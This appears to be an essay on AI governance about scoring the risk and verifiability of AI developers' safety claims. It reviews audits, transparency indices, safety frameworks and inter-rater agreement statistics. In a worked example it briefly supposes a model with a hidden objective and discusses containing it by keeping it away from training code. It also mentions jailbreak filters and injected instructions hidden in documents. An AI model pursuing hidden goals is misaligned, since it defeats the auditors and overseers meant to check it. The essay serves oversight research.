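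The shortage makes it harder to keep auditors independent. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar academics who have received funding from a leading AI company in the past two years, and anyone who has co-written a paper with the people under review in the past five years. Both rules are sensible, but they remove people from an already small group. Brundage works at an institute devoted to AI verification, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

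An auditor that depends on its client can have a financial reason not to audit honestly. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, they also require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still hires and pays the auditor, so such an audit would not meet AAL-3 however much access the auditor had.

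## Scoring verifiability separately from risk

Qualified auditors are scarce, so somebody has to decide which claims they check first. That decision depends on two separate ratings: how risky each claim is and how hard it is to check. Multiplying the ratings and starting with the highest product hides this information, because the product doesn't show what either rating was.

### Why one number misleads

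Suppose an assessor rates each claim's risk and difficulty of verification from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings. A claim with a risk of 5 and a difficulty of 1 scores 5, and so does a claim with a risk of 1 and a difficulty of 5. The first might be that a filter blocks requests for malware. Anyone with an account can test that in an afternoon, and if the filter fails, the company needs to fix it. The second might be a claim about saving electricity that no outsider can confirm. It would hurt almost nobody if it were wrong, so it may call for no action. Averaging the ratings doesn't help, since both claims average 3.

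Multiplying risk by difficulty also treats the ratings as quantities, but many rating scales give only an order, with no fixed distance between the points. Suppose each step on the risk scale stands for ten times as much harm. A claim with a risk of 3 and a difficulty of 3 scores 9, so it ranks above a claim with a risk of 4 and a difficulty of 2, which scores 8, even though a tenth as much harm is at stake. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines safety benchmarks for this problem, among others, and finds that some rating schemes depend on hidden value judgements.

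The chip company NVIDIA combines similar ratings in its risk framework, which *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most capable AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the formula as likelihood times severity times observability, with results from 1 to 64. Hazards that are harder to detect score higher. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a likely and severe hazard that is easy to detect scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. An unlikely and severe hazard that is very hard to detect also scores 16 (1 × 4 × 4). The company should probably remove the first hazard and make the second easier to detect.

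NVIDIA's formula makes some sense, because people who notice a hazard early can often limit the damage. But noticing a hazard is different from checking a claim about it. A company's engineers might have an alarm that alerts them to a fault within seconds, while outsiders have no way to confirm that the alarm exists.

### Three meanings of a verifiability score

Even on a scale separate from risk, a verifiability score can mean three different things for a claim such as "a filter ran on all of the product's traffic last month."

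- It is checkable in principle, because a single unfiltered request would show that it was false.
- Whether it is checkable with present access depends on who is asking. An auditor with the system logs could check it, but a customer could not.
- Whether somebody has already checked it is a matter of record. The record should give the assessor's name, the date, the version of the product and the result.

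A high score in one sense doesn't imply a high score in another. During the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms, the company could have found the gap by sending one test request. Anyone who took "the company can check this" to mean "the company has checked this" would have been wrong. Conversely, a company can delete its logs after auditors confirm a claim, so that nobody can check it again.

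Researchers who study misinformation have drawn similar distinctions. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two people independently rated 100 articles that language models had written to mislead. They scored each article's checkability from 1 (pure opinion) to 5 (densely packed with statements that could be proved false). They also scored the effort needed to verify it, from 1 (a reader can debunk it within a minute) to 5 (it makes several claims that need experts, some of which may be impossible to verify). An article can score 5 on both scales. The raters scored potential harm separately. Software agents checked whether the claims had any support, which is close to the third meaning.

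Huang and colleagues then average five ratings, including harm and cost, for their main score. This brings back the original problem, because a harm of 5 and a cost of 1 add as much to the score as a harm of 1 and a cost of 5. They also analyse the ratings separately, and no method of generating misinformation ranks first on all five.

The raters worked from the text alone and could not look anything up. The ratings therefore measure how hard an article seems to check, which may differ from how hard it is to check. An assessor who has read only a developer's system card is in much the same position.

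### An illustrative scale and four claims

The scale below is an untested illustration. It covers only the second meaning, so the assessor must first name a party and its access. Each anchor, the written description of one point on the scale, states whether that party would find out if the claim were false.

| Score | What would happen if the claim were false |
|---|---|
| 0 | The party would have nothing to go on except the developer's word |
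| 1 | The party would have other evidence, but it would probably look the same as if the claim were true |
| 2 | The party would catch some ways in which the claim could be false and miss others |
| 3 | The party would almost certainly find out, but only with more than a day's work |
| 4 | The party would almost certainly find out within a day |

Claims that nobody can check even in principle, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", get no score, because readers would wrongly take a 0 to mean that better access might help.

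The risk score rates the harm to expect if the claim is false. It also runs from 0 to 4, where 0 means no harm and 4 means a serious chance of many deaths. Assuming that the claim is false makes assessors less likely to let their doubts about it affect the risk score.

The four claims below come from a fictional developer. The outside tester has an ordinary account and the published documents, while the auditor has full access to the developer's models and records.

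| Claim | Risk | Verifiability for the outside tester | Verifiability for the auditor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks at least 95% of a published set of 2,000 requests for malware | 3 | 4 | 4 | Run the test now, and have the company repair the filter if it fails |
| Training used 12% less electricity than for the previous model | 1 | 0 | 3 | Do nothing, but write "the company says" when repeating it |
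| The model stayed below the danger threshold in unpublished tests on nerve agents | 4 | 0 | 3 | Send in an auditor, and don't accept the claim as a reason for release until then |
| The model has no hidden objective | 4 | 1 | 2 | Limit what the model can do, or hold it back, because an audit won't settle the matter |

Multiplying risk by difficulty would lead the auditor to look into the electricity claim first. If we add 1 to each risk score and define difficulty as 5 minus the outside tester's verifiability score, the malware filter gets 4 × 1 = 4 and the electricity claim gets 2 × 5 = 10.

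The last two claims have the same risk and are almost equally verifiable for an outsider, but they call for different decisions because better access helps much more with one than with the other. An auditor with access could read the threshold for the nerve-agent tests and rerun them. If the company refused access, the rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for restricted evidence would allow the claim to appear only as background. They add that a laboratory's inability to satisfy even confidential review is itself information about the claim.

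Someone has to decide what to do about the possible hidden objective while the claim remains in doubt. They could work out what harm the model could do if the claim were false and limit what it is allowed to do accordingly, for example by keeping it away from the code that trains its successors. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further, arguing that if regulation relies on evaluations, developers should have to declare the assumptions behind those evaluations, such as that the testers have considered every serious threat and found everything the model can do. Regulators should then halt development if the developer can't adequately justify these assumptions.

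Barnett and Thiergart also say that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a regulator who followed the rule literally might have to stop a lot of work. Some regulators will find that too strict, but they still need a default for high-risk claims that nobody can check, because otherwise developers gain by making them.

### Whether the most serious claims are the hardest to check

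In most of machine learning, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the more a claim matters, the more strongly researchers are expected to publish enough for others to repeat the work. They argue that safety claims about the most capable models often reverse this, and they call the reversal an "evidential inversion". Their five examples range from a result on a standard test such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, to a developer's conclusion about systemic risk. They rate the ImageNet result's consequence as low to moderate and its reproducibility as high, because the code, the weights and a fixed test set are available. The conclusion about systemic risk could shape how governments act, but they rate its reproducibility as "near zero".

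Vishwarupe and colleagues judged this rather than measuring it. They gave each kind of claim one rating, without sampling actual claims or using a scoring procedure. They drew partly on published transparency scores, but those scores compare companies, so they can't show whether a company's most serious claims are less reproducible than its minor ones.

The claims also shift along the list from measured results to conclusions. A conclusion that a risk is low would be hard to reproduce even if the risk were trivial, so the seriousness of a claim may not be what makes it hard to verify. Their imaginary paper also complicates the pattern, because it includes a safety result on public HarmBench prompts that they place in the public tier.

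Still, we have good reason to expect some inversion, because the materials that would settle a claim about weapons can themselves be dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues also point to the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the AI Security Institute and another British institute evaluated the model. But outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied largely on its own methods. Seth and Sankarapu similarly consider the audit gap structural for serious absence claims. They describe their argument as qualitative and say they have not proved a trend over time.

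To measure the inversion, researchers could draw a few hundred published claims at random, have one group rate their risk and another rate their verifiability, and check whether the two sets of scores are negatively correlated. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University, 2026) examines a related question in arms control, whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the most weight (2.0 each), followed by whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover (1.5 each). The independence of the inspectors and provisions for "national technical means", such as a state's own satellites, count for less.

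Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. The Open Skies Treaty's score of 36.47 was above the high-risk average, so the low-risk average must be below 22.5 and the high-risk average at least 60% above it. Some agreements were striking exceptions to this pattern. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, scored only 18.82, while START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 58.69.

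Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The two superpowers had equal reason and equal ability to insist on inspections, while treaties among many states tend to have weaker verification. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran doesn't fit this explanation. It has the fourth-highest score they list (48.82), although several powers negotiated it and only Iran's nuclear programme was subject to inspection.

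The 13.97 points deserve some caution because the work came out of a two-day research sprint, and the article reports no significance test and no second person's ratings. Wan and colleagues also chose the weights, although readers can change them in an online tool. The score measures how much checking a treaty provides for, not how checkable a claim is. But because they left danger out of the verification score, they could examine whether the two go together, which a combined score would not have allowed.

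At least on average, the Uppsala result is the opposite of the evidential inversion, but both could be true. States that fear cheating can refuse to sign without inspections, while the public has had little power to refuse a new AI model. The Uppsala paper predicts that closer oversight of AI will remain selective, and that reporting duties will be much easier to introduce than deep access to models and training data.

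### When separate scores run together

Assessors may fail to distinguish two qualities even when each has its own scale. The innovation laboratory of a global bank asked a panel of technologists, developers and business staff to watch vendors demonstrate ten platforms for building AI agents. The panel then scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, such as memory, planning and explainability. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) found that the nine sets of scores were almost interchangeable.

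They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely several scores move together. It compares the variance (the spread) of the total scores with the sum of the variances of the separate scores. If the nine qualities were unrelated, the two would be about equal and alpha would be near 0. In the bank's data, the separate variances add up to about 26, and the variance of the totals is about 198. Alpha is therefore 9/8 × (1 − 26/198), or about 0.98, where 9/8 corrects for the number of qualities.

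Ali and colleagues think the cause is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. They estimate that the panel's nine scores measured about one and a half separate qualities. It would be odd for memory and support for open standards to rise and fall together so closely across such different products, though the scores could also match because strong companies build products that are good at everything. The panel did distinguish ease of use, whose rank correlation with the total was 0.66, compared with at least 0.93 for each of the other eight qualities.

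This evidence comes from a related task, since the panel rated products rather than the verifiability of claims. A similar effect seems likely when one person rates both risk and verifiability. For instance, an assessor impressed by a frank and well-written risk report might rate its claims as both less risky and easier to check. Cronbach's alpha doesn't measure whether raters agree, and nobody can calculate their agreement because the bank did not keep each person's marks.

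Ali and colleagues recommend giving raters separate evidence for each quality, and either having them score the qualities in different sessions or assigning each quality to a specialist group. For AI claims, one group could score the risk of every claim while another rates verifiability without seeing the risk scores.

They also propose pass-or-fail gates before any scoring. A platform would have to show, for example, that it takes only authorised actions, keeps a complete record of them and resists malicious instructions hidden in documents. A platform that fails any gate would be excluded, whatever its other scores, and the rest would be ranked by weighted average. H2O.ai scored highest in the bank's ratings, with 69.2 points out of 90, but under this rule it would lose to the lowest-scoring platform, with 32.0, if it failed a gate and the other platform passed them all. The bank's exercise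 had no such gates.

Pass/fail gates would also suit claims about AI. A claim could fail if it doesn't name a version of the model, or if no observation could prove it false. A regulator could add that a claim with a risk score of 4 counts as grounds for release only if it scores at least 3 for verifiability by some independent party and that party has actually checked it. The check has to be a separate condition because the verifiability scale measures only whether a party could check the claim.

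*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) proposes a less drastic way to stop strengths from hiding a weakness. Developers would report a six-part standard called Verification Coverage beside capability scores. The standard has a "minimum-composition rule", which presumably means that the weakest part sets the overall grade. Baker and colleagues reason similarly about treaties, where a cheat would exploit the weakest check. But a developer with one serious gap would get the same grade as one that has done nothing, so readers also need to see the six parts.

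### Whether verifiability can undermine accountability

All of this assumes that it is good for claims to be verifiable. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that the pursuit of verifiability can make companies less accountable. In the abstract, they aim this objection at cryptographic and statistical methods for checking specific claims when outsiders have little access. These methods require researchers to turn a messy question about a company's conduct into one that a computer can answer. They say the assumptions behind this step have gone unexamined and contain systematic fallacies. They argue that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and that the public ends up trusting a process it shouldn't.

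An official might conclude from a cryptographic proof of which model answered that the whole product is safe, and stop asking about the filter, which the proof may not cover. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes a similar problem with tools that explain an AI system's decisions, including in insurance. Companies can produce explanations that satisfy regulators without changing the decisions.

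*Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes that developers publish signed, machine-readable records of a model's risks. The paper acknowledges that a signature doesn't make a record true, and that without outside validation the records could become "compliance theater". It also suggests that regulators need to trust only the chain of verification, not the developer, but this works only if someone in the chain has tested the claims in the record.

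Another answer is to combine technical checks with other methods. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would verify how AI chips are used, but concedes that a device can't detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. It suggests adding inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is a good reply, and close to the mix of technical and non-technical verification that Paris and colleagues call for, but someone would have to pay for the inspectors as well as the devices.

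The rule that developers must declare their assumptions answers the objection about unexamined assumptions most directly. If a company had to write "we assume that the filter was on", an auditor would know to check. But developers can't declare an assumption that nobody thought of. Anthropic had not considered its contractors' platforms in its February 2026 risk report, so it probably would not have declared the assumption that the classifiers were running there.

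The objection also applies to verifiability scores, because a developer could raise its average score by dropping hard-to-check claims about serious risks. An assessor can guard against this by listing the serious risks the developer has made no claim about.

Companies can also be accountable for claims that outsiders couldn't check. When Cruise executives claimed "Level 4 autonomy", investors lacked the records to test the claim, but the court still let them sue. A low verifiability score therefore shouldn't excuse a company whose claim turns out to be false. It may even be a reason for a harsher penalty, because nobody else could have caught the error.

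## How many published claims outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a small audit of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. An outsider could validate 13 of the claims (21%) using only the information released alongside them.

Larger studies have graded how well claims are supported, how much companies disclose, and how firmly they commit to safety measures. Their percentages measure different things from Chaudhury's.

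### What developers leave out

Chaudhury scored the claims on a custom six-field rubric designed to measure whether an outsider could reproduce each one. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what the test had used.

If a developer writes that its model is "highly resistant to jailbreaks", nobody can tell what result would contradict the claim. "The model refused 98% of jailbreaks" is clearer, but a tester still needs to know which jailbreaks the developer tried, how often, and who graded the answers. If the developer explains all that but keeps the jailbreaks private, the tester knows how the test was run but can't repeat it. A developer can fix vague wording by rewriting a sentence, and can supply missing details in an appendix. Releasing the jailbreaks is harder because attackers could use them, so an auditor may need to check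 this version of the claim. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address the failures in the sample.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% is a rough figure. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because claims from the same document tend to share its strengths and faults. The audit also covers fewer than four claims per document, while a long system card may contain hundreds, so the figure depends heavily on which claims Chaudhury picked. The abstract doesn't give the selection method or the number of raters.

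Read literally, Chaudhury's question also leaves out checks that need only access to the product, such as asking the model a question in Welsh. The 21% may therefore understate what a determined outsider could check.

### Well-supported claims

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, also listed for ICML 2026, used a much larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a set of standard tests run by Stanford researchers. Mahule graded the claims on a three-point scale aligned with policy from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

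| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule's percentage is nearly twice Chaudhury's, but the two don't compare numbers of verifiable claims because the audits used different grades. Judging by the names of the grades, a "well supported" claim has good evidence behind it, and a "directly verifiable" claim is one an outsider can check. If a developer describes a careful internal test in ten pages but publishes none of the prompts, its claim has good support, but nobody outside can repeat the test. A claim that a model speaks Welsh may come with no evidence and still take only five minutes to check. The two audits also drew on different documents and may have divided the text into claims differently, which can change a percentage by itself.

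Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure, calculated by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the 412 claims and measuring how much the percentage varies. A simple formula that treats every claim as independent gives almost exactly the same interval. The interval is probably too narrow, because the claims came from only 92 documents and developers often reuse wording from one model card to the next. It also doesn't account for the chance that another rater would have graded the claims differently.

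The figure for safety claims is less certain still. The abstract doesn't say how many there were, and the smallest total that fits both percentages is 57 (15 well supported and 16 unsubstantiated). With 57 claims, the 95% interval for the 26.3% that were well supported would run from about 17% to 39%, which includes the overall figure. If there were several times as many safety claims, the gap between the safety and overall figures would be much harder to attribute to chance.

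The 38.1% figure also covers HELM reports, which come from outside testers. These testers publish their methods, so their claims may be better supported than those in the model cards. If so, the figure for developers' own claims would be lower.

### Silence about promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It splits the commitment to protect model weights, for instance, into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

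A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, journalism or outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The published abstract by Wang and colleagues gives an average score of 52% (53% in another version of the paper), with OpenAI highest at 83%. Apple scored 13%. The 16 companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

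One version also gives an average of 22.9% for weight security in its results section, which is inconsistent with the companies' scores. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each. Even if the other two companies had met two each, the average would be below 21%. If they had met one each, it would be 17%.

A score of zero means that the search did not find sufficient evidence, so a company with excellent protection for its weights could score the same as one with none if it disclosed nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They still think it fair to score companies on their disclosures, because the promises were public and prominent, but they accept that full openness about security measures could weaken security. Some of the companies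 largely don't develop models, so the commitment on weights hardly applies to them.

High scores can be misleading too. The average for watermarking and provenance (ways of showing that AI made a picture or recording) was 92.2%, the highest of any commitment. But half the companies don't make models that produce images or sound, and many of them got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that do averaged 83.9%.

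Vague promises also led the scorers to be generous. Companies had promised to "protect children", so Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. An assessor can verify that Meta has these partnerships, but that isn't enough to establish whether it protects children.

### What the newest transparency index adds

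*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Eight of the 13 disclosed how they protect the model's weights from theft. The paper attributes the improvement on Wang's result partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index when researchers asked them directly.

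IBM scored zero for weight security in the earlier study, but its marks in the index show that it is one of the eight. The change shows how a company can go from zero to a point by publishing something, though the indicator in the index is less demanding and the scores don't show when IBM began protecting its weights.

The index team asked companies to submit reports, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent search them too. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and, on eight, missed information the researchers had found. The team then sent every company its provisional scores, which rose by an average of 9.71 points out of 100 after the companies replied. A search of public documents can therefore miss much of what a company discloses or is willing to disclose.

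The final average score was 40.69, with scores ranging from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average in 2024 was 58, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team had replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators, made several stricter, and assessed a different list of companies. Some disclosure did decline, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it no longer did.

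The indicators about evaluations are the most useful part of the index for judging verifiability. The team counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had released the code and prompts.

| Subject of the evaluation | Companies that published results | Companies that released enough to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Its risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
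| How well mitigations work | 3 of 13 | 0 |

"Mitigations" here means changes made to the model after its main training, such as teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The table therefore doesn't cover filters or monitoring around the model. The rule about code and prompts also penalises a company for withholding a dangerous test, even if it shows the test to an auditor in confidence. Nobody disclosed how far the model's training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score came from memorised answers.

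These results describe the developers' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. All the large developers have since released newer models.

The index awards points for disclosure, but an outsider often can't tell whether a disclosure is true. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, show this for statements about training data. Questioning a model can't reveal whether its developer got people's consent to use their data, or paid its data workers what it claims. Failing to get a book's text out of a model also doesn't show that the book was missing from its training data, because a model can memorise a text without readily reproducing it.

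With direct access to the disclosed data, researchers could use statistical methods to test whether the developer trained on it. They would find it much harder to confirm the absence claim that the developer used nothing else, because they wouldn't know what other data to look for. A developer can therefore earn full marks for publishing a complete and honest list of sources without giving readers a way to confirm that it is complete.

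### Third-party checks in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the policies in which companies describe how they will handle severe risks. The organisation SaferAI graded 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it revised in 2026. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one, depending on how fully its framework described the relevant practice. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

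An 18% score is a weighted average of grades for detail and commitment, not the share of the framework that outsiders could check. A grade of 25% means that a company has partially addressed a criterion, and 50% means that it has addressed it moderately well. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious. A company that copied the best passage from its peers on every criterion would score only 54%.

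The criteria on outside verification had some of the lowest scores.

- **Security for model weights.** Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to verify that their security was sufficient. Both scored 25%. Anthropic mentioned independent audits that it planned but had not made mandatory, and OpenAI described audits for models with "High" capability but gave no detail for the more dangerous "Critical" level.
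- **Safeguards against misuse.** OpenAI and G42, an AI company, scored 25% for outside verification that these safeguards were sufficient, and both left it to their own discretion. Anthropic scored 10% for saying that it would seek outside input.
- **Freedom to report.** All 12 companies scored 0% on a commitment not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

Even a willing auditor would struggle to check many of these promises because they set no threshold. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as allowing no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts to succeed. Many frameworks also say that the company "may consider" a measure or will act "as appropriate". California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but such wording would make a violation very hard to prove.

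SaferAI read only the frameworks, so its scores don't measure what companies do. A company with strict internal checks would score badly if its framework were short, and a company could score well for a detailed promise it had broken. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. It discloses this and publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

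SaferAI's exact scores are out of date because some of the frameworks have changed since. It graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers have published or updated fuller frameworks, and that Anthropic's includes commitments to third-party audits. But the weaknesses SaferAI found have not disappeared. The frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

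### Whether safeguard claims are harder to check

The audits show that companies publish much less about their safeguards than about what their models can do. All 16 companies in Wang's study reported capabilities, but only five published enough to earn any points for weight security. In the transparency index, four times as many companies published capability evaluations as mitigation evaluations. Outsiders who have to rely on published material will therefore usually find safeguards harder to check than capabilities.

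This could be because companies prefer to publish good news about their products. Advertising a model's abilities helps sell it, and the White House commitments required companies to report those abilities. To show that safeguard claims are inherently harder to check, researchers would have to compare claims for which companies had released similar amounts of evidence.

The index allows only a crude version of that comparison. Two of the 12 companies that published capability evaluations (one in six) made them reproducible, and none of the three that published mitigation evaluations did. But three companies are far too few to show a difference. If mitigation evaluations were just as likely to be reproducible, the chance of finding none among three would still be (5/6)³, or about 58%.

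Mahule's lower figure for safety claims doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures support and because "safety claims" is a broader category than safeguard claims. For example, the claim that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent is about both safety and capability. Chaudhury's abstract gives no separate figures for capabilities and safeguards, and SaferAI didn't grade claims about what models can do.

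The audits don't establish that safeguard claims are generally harder to check than capability claims. Which is harder probably depends on the specific claim and on who is checking, since an auditor with logs would find it much easier to confirm that a filter ran than to confirm that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

A better study would take matched pairs of claims from the same developers, such as "the model solves 80% of these problems" and "the filter blocks 80% of these requests". Assessors would rate the verifiability of each claim twice, once for a member of the public and once for an auditor with internal access. If safeguard claims scored lower only for the public, more disclosure or more audits could close the gap. If they also scored lower for the auditor, the claims themselves would be harder to verify.

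### Which results can be compared

Of the five studies, only Chaudhury's and Mahule's counted claims. The others graded companies, so their averages don't measure the share of claims that are true, supported or checkable. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the White House study used a method from the first edition of the index, so it is less surprising that both found large differences between companies.

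| Study | What it counted | Who rated | Main result | A valid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | 61 claims, by whether an outsider could check them from what the developer released | Not given in the abstract | 21% directly verifiable | With a later sample chosen and rated in the same way |
| Mahule | 412 claims, by how much support they had | Not given in the abstract | 38.1% well supported | Safety claims with the other claims in the sample, if the number of each is known |
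| Wang and colleagues | 480 pairs of company and indicator, by whether the company's documents showed that it had acted | Two authors separately, then the whole team on disagreements | Average of 52% | Companies on the same commitment, if it applies to both |
| Wan, Klyman and colleagues | 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, by whether the company disclosed the information | Two team members separately, then discussion and replies from companies | Average of 40.69 out of 100 | Companies in the 2025 edition, or the nine unchanged indicators across years |
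| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 780 pairs of company and criterion, by how fully the framework described the practice | One researcher for governance and another for the rest, then two reviewers | Median of 18% | Frameworks graded in the same revision |

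## Measuring whether assessors agree

Chaudhury's audit found that an outsider could directly verify 21% of 61 claims by developers. If another careful assessor rated the same claims and got 40%, the figure would reflect the assessor's judgment as much as the claims themselves. Two assessors could also both get 21% but select different claims as verifiable. Researchers therefore have several assessors rate the same claims separately, then compare the ratings claim by claim. How closely the ratings match is called inter-rater agreement.

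### Collecting the ratings

The order of the steps matters, mainly because assessors who have discussed a claim no longer give independent evidence about it.

1. Fix one numbered list of claims, so that everyone rates the same statements.
2. Give everyone the same evidence pack, which contains the developer's documents, the product version, the rating scale and a statement of whose access they are rating. Otherwise one assessor may give a higher score only because they found an appendix that the other missed.
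3. Have at least two assessors rate every claim without seeing each other's ratings.
4. Save these first ratings, and calculate agreement from them with an interval.
5. Only then let the assessors discuss their differences and settle on final ratings.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through comments on social media, also reports how well its annotators agreed before discussion. Two annotators rated samples separately and then settled their differences. Agreement measured after the discussion would be 100%, and readers could not use that figure to predict how a new assessor would rate the samples.

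Assessors can practise together first, as long as the practice claims stay out of the agreement calculation. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, James (2026) says that feedback and well-chosen examples make new annotators more consistent. James also warns that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing people into superficial judgements.

### A worked example

Suppose two assessors, A and B, rate 50 claims as not, partly or directly checkable by an outside tester. These numbers are invented.

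| | B: not | B: partly | B: directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: not | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| A: partly | 5 | 12 | 4 | 21 |
| A: directly | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 11 | 50 |

The assessors gave the same rating to 14 + 12 + 7 = 33 claims, so their exact agreement is 66%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A rated 36% of the claims "not" and B rated 40% "not", so if their ratings were unrelated, both would choose "not" for about 0.36 × 0.40 = 14.4% of claims. The same calculation gives 16.0% for "partly" and 4.8% for "directly", for a total chance agreement of 35.2%.

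Cohen's kappa measures how far the assessors got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.66 − 0.352) / (1 − 0.352), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

With only 50 claims, the 0.48 is imprecise. A common approximation for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement, c the chance agreement and n the number of claims. This gives a standard error of 0.103 and a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.68. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 200 claims.

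The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, which is doubtful when several come from one system card. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used human ratings of 50 answers that came from only 33 prompts, so it calculated its intervals by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers. For claims about AI, an analyst could likewise resample whole documents.

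Kappa counts all disagreements equally, although "partly" is closer to "directly" than "not" is. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. With linear weights on a three-point scale, a one-step difference counts as half an agreement and a two-step difference counts as none. The assessors agreed on 33 claims, differed by one step on 16 and differed by two steps on one, so their weighted agreement is (33 + 8) / 50 = 82%. The same weights applied to chance agreement give 59.2%, so weighted kappa is (0.82 − 0.592) / (1 − 0.592) = 0.56.

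Quadratic weights give three quarters of full credit when ratings differ by one step, which raises the result to 0.65. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes using a model to score the advice that AI systems give to professionals, and would require a linearly weighted kappa of at least 0.61 between the model and human experts. The two invented assessors would fail that test but pass it with quadratic weights. Because the choice of weights can change the outcome, an analyst should make it before seeing any ratings.

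The totals hide much of the disagreement. Each assessor called 11 claims (22%) directly checkable, but they agreed on only seven of them. Of the 15 claims that at least one assessor named, eight were on one list only. If the assessors published separate audits, the matching totals would make one seem to confirm the other.

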